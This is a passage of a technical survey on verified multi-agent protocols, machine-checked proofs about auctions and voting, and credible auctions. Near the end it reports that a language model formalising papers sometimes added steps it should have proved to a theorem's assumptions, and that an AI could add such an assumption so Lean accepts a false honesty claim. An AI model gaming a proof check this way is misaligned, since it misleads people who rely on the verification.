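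The hard part of the proof is the sequence P₁ ; P₂, because some agents may have started P₂ while others are still in P₁. An agent that has moved on has already sent every message it had to send in P₁. Channels deliver messages in order, so those messages are available to the slower agents. The central step, the Zipper lemma, shows that the slower agents can always finish P₁ in a way that is consistent with what the others have already done in P₂.

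Because actions are opaque, the guarantee holds for any answer a language model gives, as long as it gives one. In ZipperGen, the Python implementation of the language, the derived program controls when to send a message and calls the language model only to produce the content. This also removes a cause of the deadlocks that remained in TraceFix's simulations, where agents took permitted steps in the wrong order.

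The theorem assumes that no messages are lost, every action returns and every loop ends. A call to a language model that never returns blocks every agent that depends on it, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The deadlock at the depot in the last section could also reappear if two carriers each took the dock and the forklift inside an opaque action. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both actions finish.

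A guarantee that every partial run can be completed also does not ensure that a run will finish. In another example, two language models assess whether a patient has sepsis, then exchange reasons and reconsider until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Without the limit they could disagree forever, yet every partial run could still be completed, because they might agree in the next round. The loop is certain to end only because the programmer put a counter in its condition, which the theorem does not cover. The models may also agree on the wrong diagnosis.

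A deadlock-free workflow can still be a poor specification. In the review example, the Executor may finish the plan before the Reviewer objects. Bollig and colleagues intended this, since they meant the critique to influence only the summary. A principal who wants approval before execution has to write that order into the workflow, and projection then preserves it.

### Workflows written at run time

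The theorem applies to every well-typed workflow, including one that a language model writes while the system is running. The model only has to produce one valid workflow, which is easier than writing four separate programs whose messages match in every branch. ZipperGen then checks, projects and runs that workflow like any other.

Bollig and colleagues tried this with six language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model had to split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x) among three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. If the calculation involved a division by zero, the answer had to be 0. They ran each model ten times, allowing up to eight attempts per run to produce a valid workflow.

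GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never succeeded. The other three produced a valid workflow in 28 of their 30 runs. All 28 ran to the end, but only 22 gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow at the first attempt every time but still got four of its ten answers wrong. The faulty workflows replaced only the fraction with 0 when x was 3, which gave −10. Newer language models would probably do better on such a small task, but ZipperGen would still only reject badly formed workflows, and couldn't detect that a well-formed one calculates the wrong thing.

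### Protocols without a fixed order

A workflow prescribes an order even where none is necessary. In a purchase, for example, it may not matter whether the buyer pays first or the seller ships first. Information protocols leave the order open and specify what an agent has to know before it may send a message.

The best-known language for them is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. Each message in BSPL lists pieces of information. A piece marked "in" is one that the sender must already know. A piece marked "out" is one that the sender must not know yet and creates by sending the message. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, give this example:

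| Message | Sender | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | – | Order number, item |
| Shipment | Seller | Order number, item | Shipping status |
| Payment | Buyer | Order number, item | Payment |

The buyer may pay at any time after sending the request. If the payment arrives before the request, the seller learns the order number and the item from the payment and can ship without waiting for the request. A duplicate message does no harm because it contains nothing new. The protocol therefore works on networks that reorder or lose messages, as long as agents resend lost messages, whereas Bollig and colleagues' theorem requires channels that deliver every message in order.

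This freedom also lets a designer write a BSPL protocol that gets stuck. A tool called Tango checks whether a protocol is live, meaning that every run can reach completion, and safe, meaning that no run can produce two values for the same piece of information. The purchase protocol has 12 possible complete orders of sending and receiving, which Tango reduces to a single representative order. Each check takes about a millisecond.

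Chopra and colleagues also tested a faulty version, in which Shipment creates the payment information instead of the shipping status. This version is not live, because no message can supply the status. It is also unsafe, because the buyer and the seller can create different payment values at the same time. For each error, Tango reports a run that demonstrates it.

Agents also have to stick to the protocol when they send messages. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) places a conventional program called an adapter between each agent and the network. The adapter records every message the agent has sent or received, a record that the monitor in TraceFix lacked. It then offers the agent only the messages the protocol allows at that point, as forms with the known values filled in. If the agent completes both an acceptance and a rejection of the same quote, the adapter sends neither. Christie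 and colleagues prove that agents built this way can reach only states that the protocol allows, and that the adapter does not rule out any of those states.

An adapter has access only to its own agent's messages, so it can't prevent every conflict between agents. BSPL has a third mark, "nil", for information that the sender must not know and does not create. A designer can use it to let a buyer accept a quote only if the buyer has not heard that the seller withdrew it. But if the acceptance and the withdrawal cross on the network, both agents have followed the rules, and the designer has to specify in the protocol what happens next.

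*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) addresses such conflicts with a higher-level language that a compiler translates into BSPL. The designer states who has priority over each piece of information and which actions exclude each other. In the paper's purchase protocol, either side may name the item or the price, but the buyer has priority over the item and the seller over the price. The compiler adds the necessary coordination, for instance by letting the seller name the item only after the buyer has passed on the right to do so.

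Small changes to a protocol can have unexpected effects. In the purchase protocol, a buyer may not both accept and reject a quote. Without that rule, the buyer can accept, let the seller instruct a shipper, and then reject the quote just as the shipper delivers. Langshaw's checker finds this error. For 13 protocols, checking liveness on a laptop took between 0.2 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds, and checking safety took about as long. But these protocols are small, and the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with protocol size.

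*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) also uses Langshaw to model the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for purchases by AI agents. The protocol's specification consists of data formats, prose and examples, and it tacitly assumes that a shopper's agent waits for each reply before sending the next request. If the agent changes an order and confirms it without waiting, the confirmation may arrive first, and the shop then processes the old order. In the Langshaw version, a confirmation depends on the shop's reply to the order, so the agent cannot send it too early. To change an order, the agent cancels it and creates a new one, but the shop cannot tell this from a real cancellation.

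An agent built on this version completed purchases with Google's reference server. The agent's code had 97 lines, plus 163 for a program that translated between the two protocols, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The test shows that the approach is feasible, but it covered only one part of the standard and did not fully check that the two protocols agree.

Chopra and colleagues criticise workflows and choreographies as rigid. In *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019), the same three researchers compared BSPL with four other languages, including Scribble, which uses session types, and found that BSPL could express all their test cases while requiring less of the network. They developed BSPL, so they may have picked cases that favour it. Rigidity does, however, make a separate check for deadlock unnecessary in Bollig and colleagues'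 language. A firm that runs all the agents itself may well prefer a fixed workflow. Flexibility matters more between firms, where no firm controls when the others act.

### Agents that may not want to take part

All these guarantees assume that the agents carry out their part. A live protocol still stalls if the buyer never pays, and the seller can't tell whether the payment got lost or the buyer never sent it. One of the BSPL tools lets a seller's agent send a daily reminder, up to five in total, but reminders only help if the buyer is willing to pay.

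*Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues, 2026) objects that choreographies specify what each agent does but not why it would do it. In its bookshop example, a buyer sends a title, and the seller looks up the price and sends it back. If the price is within its budget, the buyer accepts, and the two exchange the book for the money. Projection guarantees that neither agent gets stuck, but the seller may still raise the price if it expects the buyer to pay more, and the buyer may turn down a book it could afford.

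Pact is a choreographic language with three additions:

- *Choices.* The seller chooses a price instead of looking it up, and the buyer chooses whether to accept.
- *Utilities.* The protocol states what each agent cares about. All agents value money, and the buyer also values the quality of the book.
- *Beliefs.* An extra participant called "world" determines facts that no agent controls, such as the book's quality. Each agent supplies its own estimate of how likely the possible values are.

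With these additions, every protocol also describes a game that an agent can analyse before agreeing to take part. The protocol lists which factors matter to each agent but not how much they matter, because Gopinathan and colleagues assume that no sensible agent would reveal that honestly. Each agent therefore has to guess how much the factors matter to the others.

Suppose half of all books are worth 20 to the buyer and half are worth 4, and only the seller knows which. A naive buyer takes a price of 15 as a sign of a good book and expects to gain 5. A seller that anticipates this asks 15 for every book. The average book is worth 12, so the buyer loses 3 on average. A buyer that anticipates the seller's reasoning ignores the price as a signal and pays at most 12.

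Pact's solver carries out this kind of reasoning to a chosen depth, with the buyer simulating a seller that simulates a buyer, and so on. At depth zero, a higher price makes the buyer more likely to accept, so the seller asks a high price whatever the quality. As the depth increases, the buyer's probability of accepting depends less on the price. Gopinathan and colleagues point out that this reproduces aspects of George Akerlof's 1970 "market for lemons". In Akerlof's account, owners of good items also leave the market because they can't get a fair price, but the seller in Pact's example cares only about revenue and so has no reason to keep a good book.

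The solver's advice depends on the agent's beliefs about the other side, and on how many steps ahead the other side thinks. An agent's best strategy in a strategy-proof mechanism depends on neither, but Pact cannot yet check whether a protocol is strategy-proof, and it cannot compute equilibria. Gopinathan and colleagues have yet to define the language's formal semantics or prove that the translation from protocols to games is correct. Pact is a preliminary design with one worked example.

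The game also includes only the choices that the protocol marks as choices. In the programs projected from the bookshop choreography, the seller sends the book before the buyer sends the money. A buyer could keep the book and not pay, but the game omits this move, so the solver does not analyze it. The designer would have to add it as a choice, or have a third party hold the money until the book arrives.

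## Machine-checked proofs about auctions, markets and voting

The pen-and-paper proof that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in the delivery auction takes a few lines and leaves small steps, such as what happens in a tie, to the reader. A proof assistant can fill in a missing step only if it can prove it. Every definition and step must be in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

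In Lean, slightly simplified, the honesty claim looks like this:

```
def profit (b : Carrier → ℝ) (i : Carrier) (cost : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  if winner b = i then lowestRival b i - cost else 0

theorem honesty (b : Carrier → ℝ) (i : Carrier) (cost : ℝ) :
  profit b i cost ≤ profit (Function.update b i cost) i cost
```

Here b is a list with one bid per carrier, "winner b" is the lowest bidder, with ties broken by a fixed rule, and "lowestRival b i" is the lowest bid among carrier i's rivals. "Function.update b i cost" is the same list with i's bid replaced by its true cost. By the theorem, switching to an honest bid never lowers a carrier's profit. This holds for any list b, so the rivals don't have to be honest.

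*A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) formalised the selling version of this auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The team completed the proof in three systems, including Isabelle. The fourth, Theorema, was being rebuilt and could only express the theorem's statement. One review of auction theory had stated the theorem in two sentences and proved it in six. Lange and colleagues first expanded this into a detailed version on paper with nine definitions, and the Isabelle version needed three more definitions and seven auxiliary lemmas.

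The work also exposed a gap in the standard literature, which largely overlooks the case of a single bidder, where there is no second-highest bid. A formal definition has to cover this case. In Lean's main library, mathlib, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers is 0 by convention, so if a designer uses it to define "lowestRival", a sole bidder wins and is paid nothing. The honesty theorem still holds, because no other bid would have earned more, but if A were the only bidder, it would lose the 4 that the job costs it.

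### Sound designs and correct programs

A proof about an auction's design does not establish that the software running the auction implements that design. Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013), in *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, worked on both problems in Isabelle, for a VCG auction in which agents bid for bundles of items. Their theorems about the design cover any valid set of bids:

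- The auction has an outcome.
- The outcome gives no item to two bidders, includes only items that the seller has, and requires no negative payments.
- The outcome is unique.

Several allocations can be equally good, so a unique outcome requires a tie-breaking rule. The usual rule assigns each bidder a random number for every possible bundle and chooses the tied allocation whose numbers have the highest sum.

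To connect the design with a program, Caminati and colleagues defined the auction twice. One definition, in textbook style, describes the best allocation without explaining how to find it. The other is an algorithm that lists the possible allocations and picks the best. Proving that the two are equivalent shows that whatever holds for the first also holds for the second. Isabelle can then translate the algorithm into Scala, a language common in business software. Part of the equivalence proof was unfinished in 2013. According to Barthe and colleagues, a later paper by Caminati's team describes a way to automatically produce a correct, executable auction.

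The generated code stores bidders as natural numbers and prices as fractions, so a real application needs more code to convert names and decimal prices. This extra code is unverified, and a misplaced decimal point in it would corrupt the result of a verified auction.

None of the three properties concerns incentives. An auction in which winners pay their own bids can satisfy all three, even though it gives bidders an incentive to bid below their true valuations.

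### An honest run and a dishonest one

"The buyer never announces two winners" is a statement about single runs of a program. Honesty is different, because it compares what an agent earns by telling the truth with what it would have earned by lying. Barthe and colleagues therefore treat it as a relation between two runs of one program, which calculates an agent's profit. For the delivery auction, with subscripts for the two runs, the conditions are:

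| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cost₁ = cost₂ | The agent's true cost is the same in both runs |
| bid₁ = cost₁ | The agent bids honestly in the first run |
| others₁ = others₂ | The rivals' bids are the same in both runs |
| profit₁ ≥ profit₂ | The honest run earns at least as much |

The first three are assumptions and the last is the claim. The designer attaches such conditions to the program's variables and functions as types, called relational refinement types. The tool HOARe² derives from these types a list of logical conditions that together imply the claim. It passes them to SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once.

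The same six researchers had introduced HOARe² in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (2014). It checked a ten-line fixed-price auction in 0.9 seconds and the largest of the twelve test programs, which had 471 lines, in about four minutes. A person had to annotate only the main functions. HOARe² later verified VCG automatically too, once the researchers had added suitable annotations.

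Their hardest case was a construction published by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian in 2011. A buyer who uses a shortcut to assign jobs faster can make lying profitable, even with VCG payments (see the section on incentives). The construction turns any assignment algorithm, including a shortcut, into a mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. Honest reports are best on average if the other agents are honest and the designer knows the probabilities of their possible costs.

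The mechanism replaces a carrier's report with a stand-in before running the algorithm. To choose the stand-in, it draws a set of random reports from the known probabilities and holds an internal VCG auction, in which the carrier competes with invented carriers for one of them. A stand-in is worth more to a carrier if submitting it would bring a better result on average. Since honesty is a dominant strategy in VCG, the carrier has no reason to misreport its costs.

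These averages are correct only if the other carriers' stand-ins are distributed exactly like honest reports. The SMT solvers could not prove this condition or two less interesting ones. Barthe and colleagues proved the two lesser conditions by hand in the proof assistant Coq. They proved the main one in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for comparing programs, by rewriting the mechanism's code in stages until it became a program that only draws one random report. This manual work took the most time. The result covers only an idealised mechanism that can calculate the averages exactly, and it takes some facts about basic operations, such as averaging, as axioms.

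Barthe and colleagues suggest that a designer could send participants a formal proof, which they would check automatically without having to understand it. This would suit software agents better than people. The parents in Denver and New Orleans who distrusted the advice to rank schools honestly would probably not have trusted a Coq proof either. A carrier's agent could refuse to bid unless the proof passes the check, but it would still have to know that the buyer runs the mechanism described in the proof.

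### Checking a real exchange

Stock exchanges often set opening prices with a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers submit orders. Each order has a quantity and a limit price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Regulators require everyone to trade at one price and the auction to be fair, meaning that nobody trades while someone on the same side with a better price, or the same price and an earlier order, is still waiting.

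These rules can reduce the number of trades. Suppose two buyers offer 10 and 6 for one share each, and two sellers ask 9 and 5. Matching 10 with 9 and 6 with 5 produces two trades, but no single price suits all four traders, so a single-price auction produces only one.

*Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh, 2021) proves two algorithms correct in about 12,000 lines of Coq. One always finds a fair matching with the largest volume possible at a single price, and the other finds the largest volume when prices may differ. Coq can turn both into executable programs. A revised version in *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) needs 9,000 lines and runs faster on long lists of orders.

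A regulator can check an exchange against the verified program by comparing only the quantity each order receives. The trades themselves may differ, because there may be several correct ways to pair buyers with sellers. But researchers have proved that any two fair matchings with the same total volume give each order the same quantity. Suppose buyer A gets more shares in the first matching than in the second. Since the totals are equal, some buyer B gets fewer. If A's order has priority, the second matching is unfair, because it gives shares to B before filling A's order. If B's order has priority, the first matching is unfair for the same reason.

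They tried this on one day's data for the 100 largest stocks on a real exchange. The quantities matched for 97 of them. In each of the other three, the exchange had not matched an order that offered to sell at any price. The raw data for each of these stocks also contained an update with the auction's exact final price and its time to the microsecond, which a trader could hardly have produced. They suspect that the exchange's own system generated these updates, perhaps under a rule they did not know about. Deciding whether the three discrepancies were errors requires the exchange's complete rules.

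The proofs do not cover whether traders benefit from bidding honestly, and in this auction they may not benefit. In the example with four traders, the verified single-price algorithm matches the buyer who bids 10 with the seller who asks for 5, and sets the price at 5. If that seller asks for 8 instead, it still trades and receives 8.

### Theorems found by computer

Computers can also find theorems, especially impossibility theorems about voting. With two agents and three options there are only 36 combinations of rankings, so a voting rule is a table with 36 entries. Any requirement on the rule becomes a finite list of conditions on those entries, and a solver can determine whether any table meets them all. If none does, extending the impossibility to more agents and options requires a separate argument.

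Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, describe how Tang and Lin used this method in 2009 to reprove Arrow's theorem. Arrow showed that every method of combining rankings of three or more options into a single ranking violates at least one of a few mild conditions, unless one agent dictates the result. A computer handled the case of two agents and three options, and Tang and Lin extended the result by hand. By studying the computer's results, they also discovered a new theorem that includes Arrow's. In 2011 Geist and Endriss generated 84 impossibility theorems about extending a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets of objects.

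The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, described in the section on incentives, does not cover voting rules that use chance. Brandl, Brandt, Eberl and Geist filled part of this gap in 2018 by studying rules that choose a lottery over the options and treat all agents alike and all options alike. Such a rule is efficient if it never chooses a lottery when another would be better for some agents and worse for none. They proved that with at least four agents and four options, and if agents may be indifferent between options, every efficient rule of this kind has a situation in which some agent can gain by lying, however strongly it prefers one option to another.

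Lotteries involve probabilities, so Brandl and colleagues used an SMT solver that can handle arithmetic. The solver found that the conditions for four agents and four options contradict one another, and it returned a small subset that was already contradictory. They turned this subset into a proof that Isabelle could check. Eberl then formalised the step from four agents and options to larger numbers, which was worth doing because earlier published proofs of a weaker result had contained a mistake in this step.

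### Searching for mechanisms

In the work described so far, people designed the mechanisms. Maubert, Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel showed in 2022 that a program can instead find a mechanism that meets a designer's specification, if the number of available actions is bounded or if agents take turns. The designer can specify, for example, that honest bidding is an equilibrium and that the outcome is efficient. The specification is written in a version of Strategy Logic in which a formula can have a numerical value as well as being true or false. The search has the high complexity of Strategy Logic, so it is far from practical for designing a large auction.

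A neural network can also learn an auction from examples. Its designers train it to raise as much revenue as possible while penalising any gains that agents could make by lying. Training may reduce these gains to almost nothing in tests, but tests can miss the most profitable lie. Curry, Chiang, Goldstein and Dickerson modified such networks in 2020 so that an optimisation program could represent them exactly and calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the gain from lying. Each limit applies to a single combination of true valuations. In the delivery auction, a limit calculated for costs of 4, 6 and 9 would not show whether a carrier could gain by lying if the costs were 4, 6 and 8.

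### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, formalising even a well-known theorem took expert work. In October 2026, dozens of AI agents directed by staff at the company Axiom Math finished a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof on paper runs to about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days, according to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Most theorems about auctions have far shorter proofs.

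Two groups independently released Lean libraries for computational economics in mid-2026, both called EconCSLib. Bei, Ma and colleagues' (2026) library has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, covering VCG, Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem among others. Human experts choose its main definitions, and AI tools help with the proofs. Nikhil Garg (2026) automated much more of the process for the other library. A language model reads a research paper, translates its definitions and theorems into Lean and writes the proofs. By July it had fully formalised 20 papers, and the library had 986,391 lines of code, none of which Garg wrote. Formalising the first 13 papers and parts of about five others cost roughly $16,000 at list prices, less than $1,000 per paper.

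Other recent work goes beyond textbook results. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) formalizes the theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents may choose at random. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) is about advertising auctions in which a platform scales down bids to keep advertisers within their budgets. Lean has checked all the theorems in the paper's main sections, but not the result that its algorithm converges, which the paper cites without proving.

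*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) deals with programs that can read each other's code before they act. Such a program might cooperate only if it can prove that the other will too. Each program then reasons about a program that is reasoning about it, and people easily make mistakes when they work through such arguments by hand. The paper's Lean formalization accounts for limits on the programs' computing resources, which earlier formal work left out. It will be hard to apply to language-model agents because nobody can yet derive their behaviour from their weights.

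When proofs take little effort to produce, it is practical to check a new mechanism before using it and to repeat the check after every change. Such proofs also reveal small errors in published work. Garg's project found a missing factor of 2, several unstated assumptions, and true theorems with incorrect proofs, but no fatal mistakes. Some problems are undecidable however easy proofs become, so for some systems there will still be no answer.

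Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and Garg reports that most errors occur there. For example, the language model sometimes added a step it should have proved to the theorem's assumptions. People had reviewed the translations of only 10 of the 704 statements from the 20 completed papers. For the rest, one language model translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and another compared the result with the paper. These models may well miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code. Garg admits to being unable to tell whether one of the library's definitions is right, and most intended users know no more Lean than Garg does.

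For example, honesty is not a dominant strategy under the buyer's shortcut for assigning two jobs, so nobody can prove that it is. But an AI system told to produce a proof could add the assumption that doing both jobs always costs a carrier exactly as much as doing them separately. The shortcut then finds the cheapest assignment, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts it. The assumption excludes B, the carrier that gained by lying, because B's van can do both jobs in one trip.

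Even when the translation is faithful, its assumptions may not fit the real agents. Lean cannot check whether A has paid B to overbid, for example. Caminati and colleagues wrote that leading auction theorists did not doubt the important theorems, and worried more that the theory was insufficient for complicated auctions. They expected formal methods to have only a secondary effect, because the best-known failures come from the circumstances around an auction. In one of their examples, a government sells two licences one after the other and sets the minimum price of the second at whatever the first one fetched. The winner of the first can bid so high that no competitor can afford the second, and so gain a monopoly. Separate proofs that each auction followed its own rules would not have revealed the problem.

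## Checking the auctioneer and the other agents

A proof that honest bidding is the best strategy helps A only if the buyer runs the auction it announced. After seeing the bids of 4, 6 and 9, the buyer could invent a bid of 4.1 and pay A 4.1 instead of 6, and A would not notice. If A expects this, it has a reason to bid more than its cost.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to cheating in this way, charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot in second-price auctions. They assume that the auctioneer, here the buyer, communicates with each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened in an honest auction with different rival bids. Paying A 4.1 is safe, but paying it 3 is not, because A would have lost to a bid of 3. An auction is credible if no safe deviation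 earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules.

### Two properties out of three

An auction is optimal if no other auction gives the auctioneer a higher expected profit. Akbarpour and Li proved that an optimal auction can have any two of the following properties, but not all three. Each pair belongs to a familiar format, run with the best possible limit on the price:

| Auction | Sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
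|---|---|---|---|
| Winner receives the second-lowest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winner receives its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price falls until one carrier is left | No | Yes | Yes |

With sealed bids, the buyer sees every bid before it pays anyone. If A's payment could vary with the rivals' bids, the buyer would report whichever rival bids made that payment lowest. In a credible sealed-bid auction, A's payment therefore depends only on A's own bid. A would make no profit by bidding its cost, so it bids more, and the auction is not strategy-proof.

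The falling-price auction avoids this because the buyer never learns the lowest price A would accept. Suppose each carrier's cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and the delivery is worth 20 to the buyer. The price starts at 10, and B, the last rival, drops out at 6. An honest buyer stops there, pays A 6 and gains 14. A dishonest buyer could pretend that B is still bidding and lower the price to 5. But it knows only that A's cost is below 6, so there is a one in six chance that A drops out too. The expected gain from cheating is therefore 15 × 5/6 = 12.5, which is less than the 14 an honest buyer gains.

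The general proof is by contradiction. Under any safe deviation by the buyer, a carrier still does best by staying in until the price reaches its cost. The buyer could therefore announce the deviation as the rules of a new auction, and the carriers would act the same way. If the deviation were profitable, the buyer would earn more from the new auction than from the original, which is impossible because the original was optimal.

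The proof depends on the price limit. If the delivery were worth only 10 to the buyer, the buyer's best limit would be 5. A buyer that started at 10 instead would gain by pretending, until the price reached 5, that B was still there.

In their basic model, Akbarpour and Li also assume that the bidders' valuations are independent and come from the same known distribution, and that the bidders don't tell each other what they saw. If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer could not cheat. The auctioneer also has fewer ways to cheat if groups of bidders can share what they saw once the auction is over. Carriers' agents could do this with almost no effort, but the same openness makes it easier for a cartel to check that its members are keeping their promises.

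Sealed bids are harder to defend when the auctioneer also has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with a seller whose cost is 0 or 0.7 and two bidders who each value the item at 1 or 2. The winner pays its own bid. The best minimum price is 1 for a low-cost seller and 2 for a high-cost seller. A low-cost seller tells the first bidder that the minimum is 1 and gets a bid of 5/3. It then tells the second bidder that the minimum is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller accepts the first bid, so it receives 11/6 on average instead of 5/3. Neither bidder can detect the lie, because an honest seller might have set the minimum price that each was told.

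Banchio and colleagues prove that when the seller's cost is private and can take any value in a range, no sealed-bid auction is both optimal and credible. An auction with a rising price is still both. If the seller has to announce the minimum price publicly, the sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid is also optimal and credible.

Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, extend the result to markets for shared computing capacity, where for instance an assistant on a phone rents processing power from the building its owner is in. In their simulated markets, an operator that slightly altered payments gained at most 0.02 percent of the total value the market created, while one that invented bids gained between 0.9 and 2.2 percent. These gains are small, but an operator could collect them in every auction it runs. One of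 their remedies is to give the operator no share of the revenue, because even a tiny share brings back the incentive to cheat. A firm that bundles capacity for sale and keeps part of the payments may also gain by understating how much it has, and this remedy does not prevent that.

### Bids that the auctioneer cannot read

Cryptography offers a way around the trilemma. With a commitment scheme, a bidder combines its bid with a random number and sends only the result, which reveals nothing about the bid. Later it discloses the bid and the random number, and anyone can check that they give the same result. To change its bid after sending the result, the bidder would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible.

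*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) starts from a simple two-round auction. All bidders send commitments, which the auctioneer forwards to everyone, and then all bidders open them. The auctioneer can enter fake bids, but it has to choose them before it knows the real ones.

Requiring bidders to commit to their bids before opening them is not enough, because the auctioneer can commit to a fake bid and leave it unopened. The rules have to allow for bidders that lose their connection, so an unopened bid counts as zero. Suppose the seller runs the auction, the minimum price is 1, and the only real bidder values the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest seller earns 1. A dishonest seller commits to a fake bid of 2. If the real bid is 2, it opens the fake bid and charges 2. If the real bid is 1, it leaves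 the fake bid unopened and charges 1, so it earns 1.5 on average.

Ferreira and Weinberg therefore impose a fine for every unopened bid, and the winner receives it. With a fine of 1, the dishonest seller ends up with nothing when the real bid is 1, and its average falls back to 1.

The required fine depends on how common very high valuations are. If they become rare quickly enough, as in a uniform or normal distribution, a fine equal to the optimal minimum price is enough for any number of bidders. For distributions with more extreme values, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders, and the seller may still gain slightly by cheating. No fine works in the worst case, where the probability that a bidder values the item at more than x is 1/x. The seller can then commit to a series of increasingly high fake bids and open only those below the real bid, and the fines are too rare to offset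 the extra revenue.

The guarantee is also weaker than the original theorem in two ways. It holds only against an auctioneer that can't break the commitment scheme. Honest bidding is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer a dominant strategy, because a rival could decide whether to open its bid after seeing the other commitments.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) covers every distribution of valuations but may need more than two rounds. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) keeps the two rounds and has participants post their messages on a public channel, so the auctioneer can't show different commitments to different bidders or add fake bids after some bidders have opened theirs. This makes the auction credible for many distributions with more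 extreme values.

With several items for sale, the auctioneer can also lie about the supply. It can announce four items when it has three, as long as one of its fake bids wins the fourth. Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, prove that the two-round auction can withstand this on a public ledger if the possible sets of winners form a matroid. In a matroid, if one possible set of winners is larger than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another possible set. They also show that the auction is not credible beyond matroids. The two delivery jobs fail this condition if B will only take both jobs, while A and C want one each. B alone is a possible set of winners, and so are A and C together, but neither A nor C can be added to B.

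### Proofs about secret rules

An auctioneer may have good reasons to hide its rules. For example, carriers who see a buyer's maximum price learn something about what the delivery is worth to the buyer. The traditional solution is a trusted mediator, but the mediator can leak the secret. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) recount that Goethe left a secret minimum price for one of his poems with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher.

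Canetti and colleagues replace the mediator with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the delivery auction, their protocol would work as follows:

1. The buyer publishes a commitment to its mechanism. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism is strategy-proof and that no honest carrier loses by taking part.
2. The carriers report their costs.
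3. The buyer announces the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden mechanism produces this result from those costs.

In the simplest case, there is one carrier and the only secret is the buyer's maximum price. Both sides know two random numbers, g and h. To commit to a price of 5, which is 101 in binary, the buyer chooses a secret exponent for each digit and publishes a power of h for each 1 and a power of g for the 0, all calculated modulo a large prime. To the carrier, all three numbers look random. The buyer can't later pretend that the middle digit was 1, because it would need an exponent that turns h into the number it published for that digit, and nobody knows a feasible way to calculate one. If the carrier reports a cost of 6, the buyer can prove that its maximum is lower without disclosing it. According to Canetti and colleagues, a smartwatch could do the calculations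 for such simple examples.

Their general theorem covers any mechanism, any number of participants and any property that has a formal proof of reasonable length, for example in Lean. The buyer could therefore keep both the mechanism and the proof secret and still convince the carriers that the proof exists. The theorem relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and a public source of random numbers, and it allows a tiny probability of failure.

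The protocol leaves three problems open. The carriers report their costs publicly, which may hurt them the next time they bid. A carrier also can't use the proofs to choose between two buyers with hidden rules, because both mechanisms may be strategy-proof even if one pays far more. And the proof in step 3 shows only that the result follows from the reported costs, not that every report comes from a real carrier. If a fake carrier can report 4.1 after A has reported 4, A receives 4.1 and the proof is still valid. Preventing this requires simultaneous reports, or commitments with fines like Ferreira and Weinberg's.

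### Programs that read each other

Agents can also check one another. Suppose A and B each have a parcel to deliver in the other's area. Delivering the other's parcel costs a carrier 1 and saves the other 3. They decide once, at the same time, and make no payments. In the table, A's gain comes first:

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A refuses | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

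The carriers are in a prisoner's dilemma because each gains by refusing, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2.

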